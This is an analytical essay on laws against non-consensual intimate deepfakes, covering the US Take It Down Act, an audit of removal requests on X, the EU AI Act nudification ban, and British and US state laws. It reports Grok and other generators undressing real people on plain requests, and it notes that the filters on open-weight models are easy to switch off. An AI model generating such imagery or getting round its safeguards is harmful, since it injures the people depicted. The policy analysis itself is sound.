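President Trump signed the Act in May 2025 with support from both parties. According to a Congressional Research Service summary, it creates a new crime of publishing intimate images and sets duties for "covered platforms", which the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, enforces. The criminal part took effect immediately, but platforms had a year to prepare.

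A covered platform is a website, app or online service that serves the public and either mainly provides a forum for users' own content, as Facebook or a small message board does, or regularly publishes or hosts NCII as part of its business.

Suppose a woman finds a faked nude picture of herself on such a site. According to the law firm WilmerHale's guide on Mondaq, she has to send a written request containing:

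1. her signature, which can be electronic, or that of someone she has authorised to act for her;
2. enough information for the platform to find the picture;
3. a brief statement that she believes in good faith that she didn't consent to its publication, with any relevant details;
4. contact details.

The platform then has 48 hours to remove the picture. It must also make reasonable efforts to remove known identical copies, and hashing is the obvious way to find them. Another law firm's guide, Orrick's *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026), notes that the meaning of "reasonable efforts" is unclear. A platform that breaks the rules faces a civil penalty of up to $53,088 per violation. The Act protects a platform from liability if it removes a lawful picture in good faith.

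The Act defines an intimate picture narrowly. The picture must show an identifiable person's uncovered genitals, pubic area, anus or female nipple, or show sexual fluids or sexually explicit conduct. A woman whom Grok depicted in an ordinary bikini therefore probably can't use the Act.

This excludes a good deal of what people still make with Grok. *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou, 2026) covers about 50,000 public conversations from February and March 2026 in which Grok generated an image on X. About 3% produced a sexualised picture of a real person without their consent. Only 42% of those involved removing clothes or increasing nudity. In many of the others, users asked for a more revealing or sexualised outfit, and the resulting images may well fall outside the Act.

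The Act makes it a crime to knowingly publish such a picture, real or synthetic, without consent. If the person shown is an adult, the publisher must also have intended or caused harm. Threatening to publish such a picture is also a crime. The Act does not criminalize making a picture and keeping it private.

### The first months of enforcement

In the week before the deadline, the FTC reminded 15 companies, including Meta, TikTok and X, of their duties. On 19 May it opened a website for complaints about platforms that ignore valid requests or offer no way to make one (FTC, 2026).

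Indicator, a publication that covers online deception, checked 16 services three times between 12 and 19 May. It found a way to report a synthetic intimate picture on all of them except Apple's App Store. Some were awkward to use. The social network Bluesky, for example, required victims without an account to create one before reporting.

On 20 May the FTC sent warning letters to 12 companies that offer nudification. The template letter gave each company 48 hours to contact the FTC about its plans to comply, but wasn't a formal finding that the company had broken the law. The violation the letter describes is the lack of a way to request removal, not the undressing of people in photographs. A company could conceivably add a request form and keep offering nudification. The form would help few victims, because someone who receives a faked picture of herself rarely knows which service made it.

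The first person convicted under the Act, James Strahler of Ohio, received a 15-year prison sentence in September 2026. *First ‘Take It Down Act’ Sentencing Puts Man Behind Bars* (Cole, 2026) reports that he had sent women threats along with real and AI-generated sexual images, and posted more than 700 images to a website for child sexual abuse. He also pleaded guilty to cyberstalking and to producing obscene depictions of child abuse. His sentence is therefore a poor guide to what someone might get for posting one faked picture of a former partner.

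Raw Story's *Red flags fly over Melania's 'signature tool' for Trump DOJ* (2026) summarises a July report by Court Watch, which follows American court cases. Court Watch described three successful prosecutions, each of a man who had targeted several women, and questioned how well the law would work in more isolated cases. That is a serious limitation, because cases in which a man targets a single former partner are much more typical in the surveys than cases in which he targets many women.

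The Justice Department has also seized two internet domains, as TechSpot's *Justice Department seizes websites that published deepfake nudes of famous women* (2026) reported in June. In *Progress! Enforcement of the TAKE IT DOWN Act Gathers Momentum*, NCOSE, a campaign group that had lobbied for the Act, welcomed the seizures as the first under the law. A seizure can work against an operator who ignores every removal request, though the operator may reopen at another address.

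None of this measures how many pictures platforms have removed, or how quickly. The best evidence would be the share of valid requests that each platform met within 48 hours, but the Act doesn't require platforms to publish that figure.

*Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (2026) examined three forums used by people who make the pictures. As Fontana and colleagues summarise it, the study found that the new American regulation had not suppressed activity there. It came out in February, three months before the removal duty began, so it suggests that the threat of prosecution had little immediate effect on committed users but can't show whether the 48-hour rule works on mainstream sites.

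### Fifty nude pictures on X

The best test of removal on request predates the Act. In *Reporting Non-Consensual Intimate Media*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024) compared reporting a nude picture to X under the site's policy against non-consensual nudity with reporting it under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA). The DMCA is an American law that makes websites promptly remove material when they receive a valid copyright claim.

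The researchers generated five pictures, each showing a different invented woman nude from the waist up, with her face visible. They posted all five pictures from each of ten new X accounts, for a total of 50 posts, and waited at least ten days to see whether X would act without a report. Then, posing as the women, they reported the posts from five accounts as non-consensual nudity and, about a week later, those from the other five as copyright infringement. The messages were similar, but the copyright version was longer because X had asked for more information in an earlier trial.

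| | Copyright claim | Non-consensual nudity report |
|---|---|---|
| Pictures reported | 25 | 25 |
| Removed within 21 days | 25 | 0 |
| Time to removal | About 13 to 25 hours, 20.3 on average | – |
| Accounts that X temporarily suspended | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |

X removed all copies of one woman's picture within minutes of each other, so the 25 removals may represent only about five separate decisions. Even so, X removed every picture in one group and none in the other, which is unlikely to be due to chance.

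Other factors may explain part of the gap. X's nudity form asked for official identification, which an invented woman doesn't have, so X may have rejected or ignored some reports. Moderators might also have mistaken the posts for consensual pornography, which X allows, because they carried pornographic hashtags, or given them low priority because they averaged only eight views each. But a real victim can face the same problems, because a faked nude often looks like legal pornography and she may not want to send X her identification.

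*What does it take to get non-consensual nudity removed online?* (Hindi, 2026), an interview for the University of Michigan, quotes the study's lead author, Qiwei Li, as concluding that "Legal pressure works; platform goodwill doesn't." The study's result fits that conclusion, though it comes from one company in 2024. X now has a separate option for reporting pictures under the new Act. Repeating the experiment with that option would directly test whether the law has changed X's behaviour.

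### The ethics of the test

The researchers posted nude pictures on X and asked its staff to remove them. The pictures showed invented women, to avoid exposing a real victim, and the researchers used face-recognition software and reverse image searches to check that no face resembled a real person's. They didn't promote the posts. They chose X over Reddit partly because Reddit's volunteer moderators would have had to review the pictures.

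Asking the company for consent would spoil the result of this kind of audit. The university's ethics board decided that its rules didn't cover the study because it technically involved no human subjects. Li and colleagues regard this as a sign that researchers can't rely on such boards alone. They also acknowledge that the people whose pictures were used to train the image model had often not consented.

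The copyright claims are harder to defend, since they were legal statements from people who didn't exist. Li and colleagues argue that 25 claims added very little to the more than 150,000 that X receives in a year. I agree that the burden was tiny, and the study revealed a failure that could affect thousands of people, so it was probably worth doing. But it would be a bad precedent if many researchers started filing false claims.

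### Why copyright is a poor substitute

Most victims can't claim copyright, though the audit might suggest that they always should. The copyright in a photograph normally belongs to whoever took it. A woman may be able to claim copyright in a selfie, but not in a picture her former partner took. If a stranger makes a fake from her work portrait, the photographer has a better claim than she does.

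The procedure can also be dangerous. X requires a copyright claimant's full name, email address and street address, and passes them on to the person who posted the picture. If a violent former partner posted it, a woman hiding from him would have to tell him where she lives. *A Law of One's Own* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) argues that copyright law is ineffective for victims, partly because it was never meant to protect them.

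A request under the new Act doesn't depend on who owns the image. It must include contact details that let the platform reach the victim or her representative, but it need not include a home address.

### What victims go through

Harlan and colleagues went through the reporting steps on seven services between February and May 2026. They found that the services described the same abuse differently and put the rules in different places. On Meta's services, X and Snapchat, the wording suggested that a nude picture counted only if somebody had posted it for revenge or harassment. That could discourage a victim from reporting a picture that was made as a joke, which is the reason people most often give for sharing such pictures.

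A victim also has to keep looking for the pictures. This is distressing, and her searches may signal to a website that the material is popular. If her former partner has put spying software on her phone, he may see that she is trying to have the pictures removed, and he can then generate new ones. Harlan and colleagues also object to systems that hide a reported picture only from the person who reported it, because she may think it is gone while her coworkers can still see it.

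Interviews suggest that dissatisfaction with platforms is common. In a 2022 study, Refuge, a British domestic abuse charity, found that 95% of the survivors it interviewed were unhappy with how platforms had responded. Only 29% of them had experienced intimate image abuse on social media, so the figure mostly reflects other kinds of abuse. A more recent interview study led by Li focused on intimate images. Fontana and colleagues summarise it as finding that reporting is often "opaque, hostile, and ineffective".

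Better communication would help somewhat, and the FTC (2026) suggests numbering every request and telling victims how it is progressing. The Act also lets a victim authorise someone else to make the request, so a friend or helpline worker could spare her some of the searching and waiting. The British helpline behind StopNCII has a 90% removal rate, far better than the result on X, but that figure covers many websites and doesn't show how long removal took.

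### Removing a search result

A victim can also ask a search engine to stop showing a picture. This is often called delisting, and it leaves the picture on the original website. It can still help a great deal if she mainly fears that an employer or new acquaintance will search for her name, and it is one of the few options when the website ignores her.

Google sets three conditions for a removal request. The picture must show the person nude, in a sexual act or in an intimate state; the person must not have consented to it or to its publication; and they must not currently be earning money from it. Google's request form has a separate option for content that falsely portrays someone in this way. The condition about money makes the form harder to use for performers whose paying customers film or copy their work and post it elsewhere. These performers may have to rely on copyright instead.

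The right form can be hard to find. Indicator cites a review by Rachel Keels, a student at Cornell Tech, which found that advertisements for paid removal services can push the free forms down the search results. Some of those services don't specialise in synthetic images.

### How fast pictures spread

Research cited by Li and colleagues suggests that attention to online content peaks within 30 hours and that popular hashtags fade after 17 hours. The 48-hour limit is longer than both, and it starts only when the platform receives a valid request. If someone posts a faked picture at eight on Friday evening and the victim reports it 24 hours later, the platform can comply with the law by removing it as late as eight on Monday evening, three days after it was posted.

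Those averages come from ordinary posts, and intimate pictures may spread differently. A fake sent around a school can reach everyone the victim knows within an hour, so removing it after two days does little. If a fake would otherwise attract little notice until an employer found it a year later, removal after two days could prevent all of the harm. Fontana and colleagues point out that Grok can make and publish a picture on X in a single step, so no one can intervene before it is published.

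When Li and colleagues reported one copy of a picture in a trial before their main experiment, X left the others up, even those on the same account. The Act now requires platforms to look for identical copies, but a victim still has to contact each website separately. A slightly altered copy may not count as identical, and a newly generated picture does not.

Removal requests can't get every picture taken down. Indicator notes that many circulate in private groups, through disappearing messages that victims can't see. A platform can't delete a file that a user has already saved to his own computer. Some websites also won't cooperate. Strahler had posted pictures to a pornography site based in the Netherlands, and it went offline only when the Dutch authorities intervened after a CNN investigation.

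### Requests made in bad faith

A rule that makes platforms act quickly can also lead them to remove lawful pictures. The Electronic Frontier Foundation and other groups opposed the Take It Down Act partly for this reason. The legal scholar Jess Miers (2025), in *A Takedown of the Take It Down Act*, accepts that non-consensual intimate imagery is a serious harm but calls the law "a weapon of mass censorship".

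The incentives favour removal. Suppose a platform is 95% sure that a reported picture is lawful. Leaving it up carries a 5% risk of a $53,088 penalty, an expected cost of about $2,650. Even if the FTC pursued only one violation in a hundred, the expected cost would be about $27, which is more than most posts are worth to a platform. Removing the picture costs almost nothing, because the Act protects platforms that remove lawful pictures in good faith.

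Riana Pfefferkorn, a policy researcher at Stanford, told Indicator that this creates a "shoot first, ask questions never" dynamic. She worries that people will use false requests against transgender people, sex workers who consented to their pictures, and political speech that the government dislikes. She also expects the FTC to be more lenient with companies close to the administration, particularly X. President Trump gave critics some reason for concern when he told Congress, "I'm going to use that bill for myself too."

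Like free-speech groups, the Cyber Civil Rights Initiative, which runs the American helpline for victims, has criticized the Act, warning that it has no safeguards against false complaints and is "highly susceptible to abuse". The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) points out that copyright law lets people contest the removal of something they posted and have it restored, but the Act has no such process.

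The audit on X is some indirect evidence for these fears. The copyright claims came from invented people at randomly generated addresses, yet X accepted all 25 and suspended the accounts that posted the pictures. A company that obeys legal notices this readily will probably accept some false ones under the new Act too.

Harlan and colleagues reply that leaving a real victim's picture online does far more harm than temporarily removing a lawful one. They propose that platforms remove a picture as soon as someone states that it shows them without their consent, and then let the person who posted it appeal. That seems right for most sexual images. A performer who loses a post for two days loses some income, which matters, but the platform can restore the post, whereas it can't recall copies of a leaked or faked picture. But the argument depends on a working appeal, which the Act doesn't require.

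The narrow definition also limits the damage that good-faith enforcement can do. The Act doesn't cover a drawing of a clothed finance minister juggling piggy banks or a photorealistic image of her taking a bribe, so a platform that removed either under the Act would be misapplying it. The difficult cases involve nudity, as in a crude caricature of a president or a photograph of a naked protest.

Most of the warnings are predictions. Miers wrote almost a year before the removal duty began, and Pfefferkorn said as it took effect that the outcome was "really hard to predict". Platforms could help show whether the warnings were right by publishing how many requests they reject and how many removals they later reverse. Congress could also add a right of appeal and a penalty for knowingly false requests without making genuine victims wait longer.

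## What the law requires of those who make, offer and use generators

Removal laws such as the Take It Down Act apply only once a picture is online. A European Union ban that took effect on 2 December 2026 applies earlier, to AI systems that generate non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII). *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) added the ban to the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. The European Commission's original proposal of November 2025 didn't include it. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the Council, which represents the member states' governments, added a ban in March 2026, two months after the Grok scandal, and the European Parliament added a similar one.

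### What the European ban covers

The ban covers realistic pictures, video and audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of the person in sexually explicit activity, without that person's explicit consent. A company may not offer a system in the EU if either of these is true:

1. The system's purpose is to produce such material.
2. Such material is a foreseeable and reproducible result that needs no significant technical modification, and the system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards against it.

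The second condition matters most for ordinary image generators, because it applies even if the company never wanted anyone to make such pictures. Grok's app and website would very probably have met it in January, when they produced nudes of real people for users who simply asked.

The preamble lists the intimate parts as the genitals, pubic area, anus, exposed buttocks and exposed female breasts. This list is slightly broader than the one in the Take It Down Act, but neither covers a picture of a woman in an ordinary bikini. The ban would therefore not cover many of the pictures that Grok's account posted on X, although other laws might.

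A picture counts as realistic if it shows the person in a credible way, even if the scene is absurd or the body isn't theirs. A company therefore can't defend itself by arguing that the nude body was invented. Cartoonish pictures are exempt, as are edits that don't reveal more of the body, such as brightening an existing nude photograph or adding a caption. The exemption for edits also covers adding a threat to a leaked photograph, so a blackmailer who did this would have to be prosecuted under other laws.

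### Whether a private user is covered

The ban also applies to using a system in order to make such material, but not to producing it by accident. Stanciuc (2026) writes in *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* that the ban covers anyone who uses an app this way, and Alexandersson (2026) states explicitly in *EU reglerar nu vad AI får skapa* that this includes private individuals.

That reading is doubtful. The new regulation bans use only by a "deployer", and the AI Act defines that term to exclude people who use a system for personal, non-professional purposes. The regulation doesn't appear to have changed that definition. If it hasn't, a man who uses a generator at home to undress a photograph of his former partner doesn't break the AI Act, although the company that supplied the tool may.

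National criminal law may still apply to him. A 2024 EU directive on violence against women requires member states to make it a crime by June 2027 to make and then publish such material, where this is likely to cause serious harm. It doesn't require them to criminalise making a picture he keeps to himself.

### Which safeguards are enough

Companies had no final official guidance on safeguards when the ban began. Techkoll's *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (2026) reports that the Commission opened a consultation on draft guidelines the same day and will close it on 8 January 2027.

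The regulation's preamble suggests measures such as cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering requests and finished pictures, detecting abuse, and acting on reports. Under the preamble, measures are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or "sufficiently reduce" its likelihood. The binding text sounds stricter because it requires safeguards that "reliably prevent" the material. Neither text sets a maximum failure rate.

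OpenAI uses most of the listed measures in ChatGPT Images 2.5, but in the company's own test the main version still showed an unsafe picture for 0.52% of prompts designed to produce sexual content. Under the standard for hosted tools, a regulator would have to decide whether a result that may take dozens of attempts is "reproducible".

The system would probably pass, since OpenAI's checks seem to be among the better ones. But the company publishes no separate figure for real people, which a regulator would need most. Under the regulation, companies are also expected to correct misuse they observe, and a hosted service has little excuse for not doing so.

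The standard is harder to apply to FLUX.2 [dev], the open-weight model from Black Forest Labs. The ban covers AI systems, and under the AI Act a model generally becomes a system only when somebody adds other components, such as a user interface. Alexandersson notes that the act's usual exemption for open-source software doesn't apply to banned practices, but says it isn't clear whether the ban covers distributing a model's parameters alone. The ban much more clearly covers someone who alters such a model and offers a finished undressing tool.

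If FLUX.2 [dev] counts as a system, it is also unclear what "significant technical modification" means. Switching off a supplied filter takes so little effort that a developer probably can't rely on the filter alone. Retraining a model on sexual pictures looks more significant, but a user can instead download an adapter that somebody else has trained. The regulation doesn't settle whether adding such an adapter is a significant modification.

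In Black Forest Labs' own tests, its safeguards compared well with those of other popular open-weight models. They would compare less well with those of hosted services, which can also monitor accounts. The preamble makes some allowance for this difference, since the corrections expected of a developer depend on how it released the system, including as open source. The company has a reasonable case, but publishing the share of attempts that succeeded and testing the model after hostile fine-tuning would strengthen it.

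Many people who build tools on open-weight models would find the standard much harder to meet. *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds* (Stan, 2026) describes a test of nine leading image tools on Hugging Face. Seven undressed a woman in response to a plain request, and only 3% of the tools had any moderation.

### Enforcing the ban

Mantzarlis (2026), in *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today*, found that people in Germany and Italy could still reach nine of the ten most visited nudification sites when the ban began. The sites had received 6.3 million visits from the EU in October. They relied mainly on users to tick a box or accept a warning to confirm that they had consent.

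Under the preamble, tools meant for intimate pictures should reliably collect and demonstrate the depicted person's consent. A ticked box is unlikely to be enough, because it records only a promise by the person who wants the picture.

Mantzarlis also gave ten sites a photorealistic picture of an invented woman. None rejected it because of its content, eight began to undress her without payment and six showed a nude result for free. The test doesn't strictly prove that the sites broke the ban, because the ban protects only real, identifiable people. Mantzarlis suggests that regulators should either see how the sites process uploads or allow testing with donated photographs. That seems sensible, because a tester who used a stranger's photograph would harm the kind of person the ban protects.

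The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, it is whichever is lower (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*), so a nudification site with a turnover of €2 million could be fined at most €140,000. According to Euronews, authorities can also order a product off the EU market. That is a more serious threat to such a site, though an operator abroad may ignore both penalties.

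Tech Policy Press' *EU Moves to Regulate AI Nudification But Key Challenges Remain* points out that the Digital Services Act covers online platforms and search engines but may not cover a standalone nudification app. The Commission can still use the act to question the companies that help users find these apps. On the first day of the ban, it asked Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta how such apps reach users through their services.

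Enforcement is split between the European Commission and national authorities. Before the final vote, a national regulator told Tech Policy Press that the arrangements weren't yet fully defined (*EU Lawmakers Move to Ban AI Nudifiers But Enforcement Remains Unclear*). Under the final regulation, the Commission's AI Office supervises systems built on a general-purpose model from the same company or group, and the Commission also supervises systems embedded in very large platforms. Grok on X seems to qualify on both grounds. National authorities, which may be the least specialised regulators, would usually deal with the most numerous offenders, small sites that run somebody else's open-weight model.

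Some pages promote nudification without generating anything. For *Targeted and Ignored* (2026), Shultz, Heumann and colleagues searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament. They report that 50 members, 46 of them women, were depicted in or associated with deepfake pornography. Only eight of the 50 had manipulated pictures live on a site, and another 22 appeared on pages that linked their names to nudification tools. The researchers want the ban to cover such pages and the misuse of open-weight models. As written, the ban probably doesn't apply to a page that only links to a tool.

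### Britain and the United States

The law in England and Wales goes further, covering even fake intimate pictures that are never shared. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 made it a crime to intentionally create such a picture of an adult without consent, or to ask somebody else to create one. These offences took effect on 6 February 2026. Prosecutors don't have to prove that the maker wanted to share the picture or humiliate anyone, though a reasonable belief that the person consented is a defence. Sharing such pictures has been a crime under the Online Safety Act since 31 January 2024.

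Parliament has therefore answered the "pervert's dilemma" in law by making it a crime to create such a picture even if nobody else sees it. The police will seldom learn about one unless somebody finds it.

The British government announced in December 2025 that it would also make it a crime to create or supply nudification tools, and later planned to do this through the Crime and Policing Bill. Ministers said the ban was aimed at tools with no other purpose. A ban limited to those tools would cover a nudification app but not a general image generator with poor safeguards, which the EU's second condition does cover.

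In the United States, the Take It Down Act punishes people who publish sexual deepfakes or threaten to, but not those who only make them or supply the generator. The DEFIANCE Act would let victims sue people who share sexual deepfakes, or make them intending to share them, for $150,000 or more in damages. The Senate passed the bill in January 2026, but it also needed approval from the House of Representatives, which had not voted on the version the Senate passed in 2024.

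California went further with AB 621, a 2025 law in force since January 2026. It lets victims of deepfake pornography sue those who knowingly facilitate or recklessly assist its creation or disclosure. That can include a company that keeps providing services to a nudification site after receiving evidence of what the site does. Hosting and payment companies therefore have a financial reason to drop these sites, even if a site's operator is beyond the reach of American courts.

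### Rights over a likeness, and political pictures

None of these sexual-image laws covers a realistic picture of a finance minister taking a bribe, but a more general right over one's likeness might. In 2025 the Danish government proposed adding such a right to the country's copyright law from 31 March 2026. It would let people object when someone publicly shared a realistic digital imitation of their appearance or voice without consent, and the protection would last for 50 years after death. The proposal made exceptions for satire, parody and similar criticism, so the minister could have the fake bribe photograph removed but not the cartoon with the piggy banks.

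Tennessee's ELVIS Act, in force since July 2024, also allows lawsuits against anyone who distributes software whose main purpose is to produce a particular person's likeness or voice without permission. This fits an adapter trained to depict one actress much better than it fits a general image generator. The NO FAKES Act, which members of Congress reintroduced in April 2025, would create a similar federal right. Both make exceptions for uses such as news, satire and parody.

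Data protection law may already apply to some generated pictures of real people. According to Biometric Update's *Europe formalizes concerns about GenAI enabled nonconsensual deepfakes*, a joint statement representing 61 privacy authorities covers defamatory depictions of real people as well as intimate ones. AlgorithmWatch's *Perspectives on Article 5 AI Omnibus* (2026) called for a mandatory consent request when a system depicts real people. The EU adopted a consent requirement only for intimate material, so the requirement does not cover an ordinary cartoon of a finance minister.

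The AI Act is milder on other deepfakes and requires labels. Stanciuc reports exceptions for clearly artistic or satirical works, which still need some disclosure, but in a form that doesn't spoil them. A label helps a viewer who might believe the bribe was real, but it doesn't give the minister any say over the picture.

American courts have been wary of laws against political deepfakes because the First Amendment protects political speech, including much that is false. California's AB 2839 restricted deceptive election content and required labels on parody. Christopher Kohls, who had made a parody of a Kamala Harris campaign advertisement, challenged the law. Judge John Mendez blocked most of it in October 2024, noting that the required label would have filled Kohls's whole screen, and struck the law down in August 2025. He also struck down AB 2655, a companion law requiring large platforms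 to remove or label such content, because it conflicted with the federal law that protects websites from liability for what users post.

These rulings limit what the state may forbid, not what a private company may refuse to draw. A narrower law might still be upheld. A rule limited to realistic fakes that cause provable harm would have a better chance than one that burdens obvious parody.

### How far each law reaches

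| Law | Making a picture | Offering a tool | Publishing or hosting | Whether intent matters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU ban, from December 2026 | Yes, but probably not for private users | Yes | Left to other laws | Users must have the purpose; companies can be liable without it |
| England and Wales | Yes, from February 2026 | Offence announced in December 2025 | Sharing is a crime | Making must be intentional, but the motive doesn't matter |
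| US Take It Down Act | No | No | Yes | For pictures of adults, the publisher must intend or cause harm; platforms must remove regardless |
| California, AB 621 | Mainly if the maker also discloses it | Yes, for knowing or reckless help | Yes | Yes |
| Tennessee, ELVIS Act | Not by itself | Yes, if unauthorised likenesses are its main purpose | Yes, for unauthorised uses | Knowledge matters for publication |
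| Denmark, 2025 proposal | No | No | Yes | No |

The EU ban and the English offence complement each other, because a company's safeguards can stop thousands of users before a picture exists, and a criminal offence can still apply to someone who runs an altered model at home. A former partner who lives in a country without such an offence and never shares the picture may break none of the laws in the table.
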